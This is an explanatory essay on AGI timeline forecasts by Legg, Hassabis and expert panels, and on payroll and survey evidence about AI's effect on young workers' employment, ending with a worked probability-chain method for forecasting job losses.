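The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg defines minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and called it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By November 25 his provisional estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 was 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

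Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, which *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) takes to mean 2028 or 2029. In January he had said five to ten years, using his usual strict definition, which covers every human cognitive ability. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as adding physical intelligence like that of elite athletes. If he still requires all that, his forecast is far bolder than Legg's, because he expects a much harder event at about the same time or slightly later. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so his statements may not be pure forecasts.

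The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually exact definition of AGI for the spring 2026 survey. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The survey counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

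| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
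| Median superforecaster, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

The last two rows assume that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Experts' conditional estimate reached 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

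Legg and the median expert could both be right, because a system might do what most people typically do by the end of 2027 and still be worse than the best tenth of tax lawyers in 2040. It would also not meet the panel's definition if it surpassed professionals in every occupation except one, or if it cost ten times as much as the professionals.

Other forecasters avoid the problem by predicting a narrower event. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because this event involves one occupation at one company, observers would be more likely to agree on whether it had happened.

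### Disagreement about the same event

People who agree on what AGI means can still disagree about when it will arrive. Marcus says he shares the definition that Hassabis gave in January, but wrote a few months later that AGI won't arrive this decade. They also agree on much of what AI still lacks. Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning, and Marcus considers all three serious weaknesses too. They disagree about whether researchers can fix these weaknesses within a few years.

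Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how far experts disagree when they answer identical questions. One can divide the spread of their forecasts into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each expert's forecast} + \text{variance between experts}$$

Across all the questions, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation. If one expert thinks an event will happen between 2030 and 2040, and another thinks between 2050 and 2060, each expert's own uncertainty spans ten years and the disagreement between them is twenty years. So even when the question is perfectly clear, consulting a different expert can change the answer a great deal.

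In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, at the same organization and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timelines. The remaining disputes are about whether current methods can produce AGI, how fast AI will improve as it approaches that level, and how quickly the economy will change in response.

Company leaders expect AGI much sooner than most outside experts do. They have seen unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Recent events give some reason to think the outside experts' forecasts are too slow. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software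 tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. The same experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, although at METR's usual rate of growth it would do so in about six months.

These misses concern mathematics and software, where AI has improved fastest. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date of AGI depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly. Experts could underestimate AI's progress in mathematics by 14 years and still be right in their AGI forecast for 2050.

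### Young workers in exposed occupations

The forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, whereas payroll records show what employers have done so far. The most widely discussed study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Its data come from ADP, which handles pay for American employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

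Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

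Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no widespread job losses across the economy.

The young workers' shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Suppose a company has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and every year 25 of them turn 26 while 25 new ones join at 22. If AI leads the company to hire only 20 a year, it will have 80 young workers after four years without having dismissed anyone. The 20 people it would otherwise have hired may never know that AI played a part.

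Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where Claude mostly assists. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior staff but does not prove it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

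### Interest rates, slow hiring and education

In *The Trouble with Timing* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the decline came too early for AI to be the main cause. Almost half of it had already appeared by June 2023, and few companies could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT in the seven months after its release. The US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that Iscenko and Curto Millet consider this the most plausible explanation. Google sells AI, so its employees' research on whether AI destroys jobs deserves some caution, but the objection about timing is a good one.

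Rising interest rates explain the early decline better than the later one, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations after adjusting for how strongly interest rates affect them. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

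| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but adjusting for education halves it, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is hard to interpret because graduates mostly do work that involves text and formal knowledge, which is the work language models are best at. Adjusting for education might remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, or part of the effect of AI.

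Another explanation is that employers are neither hiring nor firing much. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points out that young adults depend on new vacancies, so they suffer first when hiring slows. Exposed occupations recruit more people straight from college, which could make their young workers especially vulnerable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. They also acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but these data can't show whether it is a small part or most of it.

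More recent figures look somewhat worse for office workers. ADP reported that private employers added 76,000 jobs in November 2026, the 17th straight monthly gain. According to Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026), education, health care and construction provided 85% of the year's new private jobs, while professional and business services lost 108,000. The article also quotes Goldman Sachs economists, who found that parts of the economy with more AI use now have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. They estimated that data centers had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. AI can evidently affect employment through companies' spending on it as well as through the work it does.

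Unemployment among new graduates hasn't followed the same pattern. Larry Fink, who heads the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 might face the highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the government's household survey for June to August and found no spike. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase over earlier summers. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a restaurant manager is missing from the exposed occupation without being unemployed.

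### What adopters did in Denmark

Exposure scores can't show whether a particular employer uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) avoided this problem by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots and linking the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks.

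They then compared changes in users' pay and hours after ChatGPT's release with changes for similar non-users. If users' pay had risen by 5% and non-users' by 4%, for example, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. Most users who saved time used it for other tasks at work, and some took on new ones, such as checking what the AI had written.

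Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young workers' employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, much as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots had not cut young workers' employment any more than other workplaces. If AI were directly replacing junior staff, one would expect the employers who use it to be cutting the most.

AI could still be responsible in ways that a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss. A company might hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, whether or not it has bought any. A company without AI might also lose customers to a competitor that has it. The study's larger limitation is that its records end in December 2024. Chatbots at that time could answer questions and draft text but couldn't complete much of a job alone, so the study is strong evidence about early chatbots but only weak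 evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### Employers' plans and other countries' records

The European Central Bank asks euro area firms about AI in a regular survey. Its economists compared 3,500 firms and found no overall difference in job creation or job cuts between those that used AI and those that did not, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026). Firms that used AI frequently were about 4% more likely to hire. In a later bulletin, the ECB (2026) reported that firms making significant use of AI expected their employment growth over the next year to be 1.3 percentage points higher than firms that did not use it.

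The ECB survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company is likely to hire people and buy new software at the same time, and would have hired anyway. The survey also covers the near future, and employers may expect something different later. RTÉ reports the ECB's findings alongside a study by Germany's Ifo Institute, in which more than a quarter of German firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years.

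Records from other countries are mixed. In Germany, the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 14% after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew 1.8%. Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo: Frühindikator zeigt starke KI-Wirkung* (2026) adds that an aging population and longer education might explain some of the drop. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernaes and Kostøl, 2026) reports a negligible difference in Norway, where employment grew 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026.

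In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell less in the jobs that AI seemed more likely to take over. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 3.2% to 3% in those jobs, and from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI. If AI were the main reason that young Canadians struggle to find work, the larger fall should have been in the exposed jobs.

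### Output and pay in the whole economy

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, American output per hour should be rising unusually fast. If AI took over a tenth of all working hours and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11%, because the same output would take nine tenths of the hours. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

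Humlum and Vestergaard mention that the delay may occur because companies adopting a major technology first spend time on training and reorganization, and the benefits come later. The economist Robert Solow similarly observed in 1987 that computers were in wide use but their effect did not appear in the productivity statistics. A low figure is therefore evidence against large-scale replacement so far, but it provides little evidence about the next few years.

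Workers' share of income looks more worrying. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). AI could contribute to this by replacing workers or by producing large profits for its suppliers, but large profits from any other source would have the same effect. If total income grows from $100 to $104 while pay grows from $50 to $51.50, workers' share falls from 50% to 49.5%, even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

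### Amodei's warning so far

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, in an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Humlum and Vestergaard report that he expected this to raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. They contrast his warning with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that, over ten years, AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain).

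Nineteen months later, American data show no sign of 10% unemployment. Private employers were still adding jobs in November 2026. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, March 2026) found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only for younger workers, and concluded that AI had had at most a slight effect on overall unemployment.

Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs has held up better. It concerned the group that has fallen behind, and the gap widened by four percentage points from July 2025 to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is less than half but still a serious loss of opportunities. The comparison is generous to Amodei because it attributes the whole gap to AI and measures young workers against their peers instead of counting jobs that have disappeared. On the other hand, the payroll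 data end before Astra's release, and there is no particular reason to expect the gap to grow at a constant rate.

The warning is probably right about the direction of change for young office workers, but there is little support so far for the size of the change or the unemployment figure. The warning was also about what "could" happen, and the period it covers has more than three years left.

### A forecast with four links

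Moving from "AI can do this work" to "people will lose this work" takes several steps, and each can have its own probability. For example, a forecaster might ask whether a country will have half as many customer-support jobs in five years. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Link | Condition | Probability if the earlier links hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI can do nearly all the tasks in the job | 90% |
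| Reliability at an acceptable cost | Errors and checking are cheap enough for AI to cost less than people | 60% |
| Adoption | Most employers use it for most of the work | 50% |
| Demand and hiring | Employers need half as many people, after any growth in demand | 50% |

The probability that all four hold is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.135$$

The forecast gives a 90% chance that AI can do the work but only about a 14% chance that the jobs will go, so the first figure should not be used as the second. Raising the 90% to 100% would lift the chance of job losses only to 15%, while raising the chance that AI is reliable at an acceptable cost from 60% to 90% would lift it to 20%. A new record on an expert exam should therefore have little effect on a forecast of job losses, and a large fall in the cost of checking AI's work should have more.

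Adoption is a real obstacle. Business Day (2026) reports that more than 70% of euro-area firms in a June survey used AI, but only 7% used it intensively. According to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg similarly expected in 2024 that AGI would exist "soon" but that its practical deployment was "decades away", partly because of the cost of AI and the state of robotics.

A chain can also make job losses look too unlikely. The links tend to succeed or fail together, since rapid progress would make AI more reliable and more attractive to employers. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with the following probabilities in each case.

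| Link | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Reliability at an acceptable cost | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Adoption | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Demand and hiring | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| All four | 50% | 1% | 26% |

Multiplying the averages gives 13.5%, as before, but the correct answer is the average of 50% and 1%, or about 26%. The mistake is to give each link its initial probability. If AI turns out to be capable, reliable and cheap, that is evidence of fast progress and should raise the probability of adoption. Employers may also skip a link, for example by halting recruitment because they believe an announcement about AGI, before they have any system that can do the work.

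None of the four links requires AGI. Narrow systems such as Waymo's taxis can replace people too, so it would be a mistake to conclude that jobs are safe because AGI is far away. Suppose that AGI, on some demanding definition, has a 20% chance of arriving within the five years. Suppose also that the chance of losing half the customer-support jobs is 50% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance is

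$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26$$

More than half of the risk comes from futures without AGI. A customer-support worker who was certain that AGI would not arrive in time could lower the estimate only from 26% to 20%.
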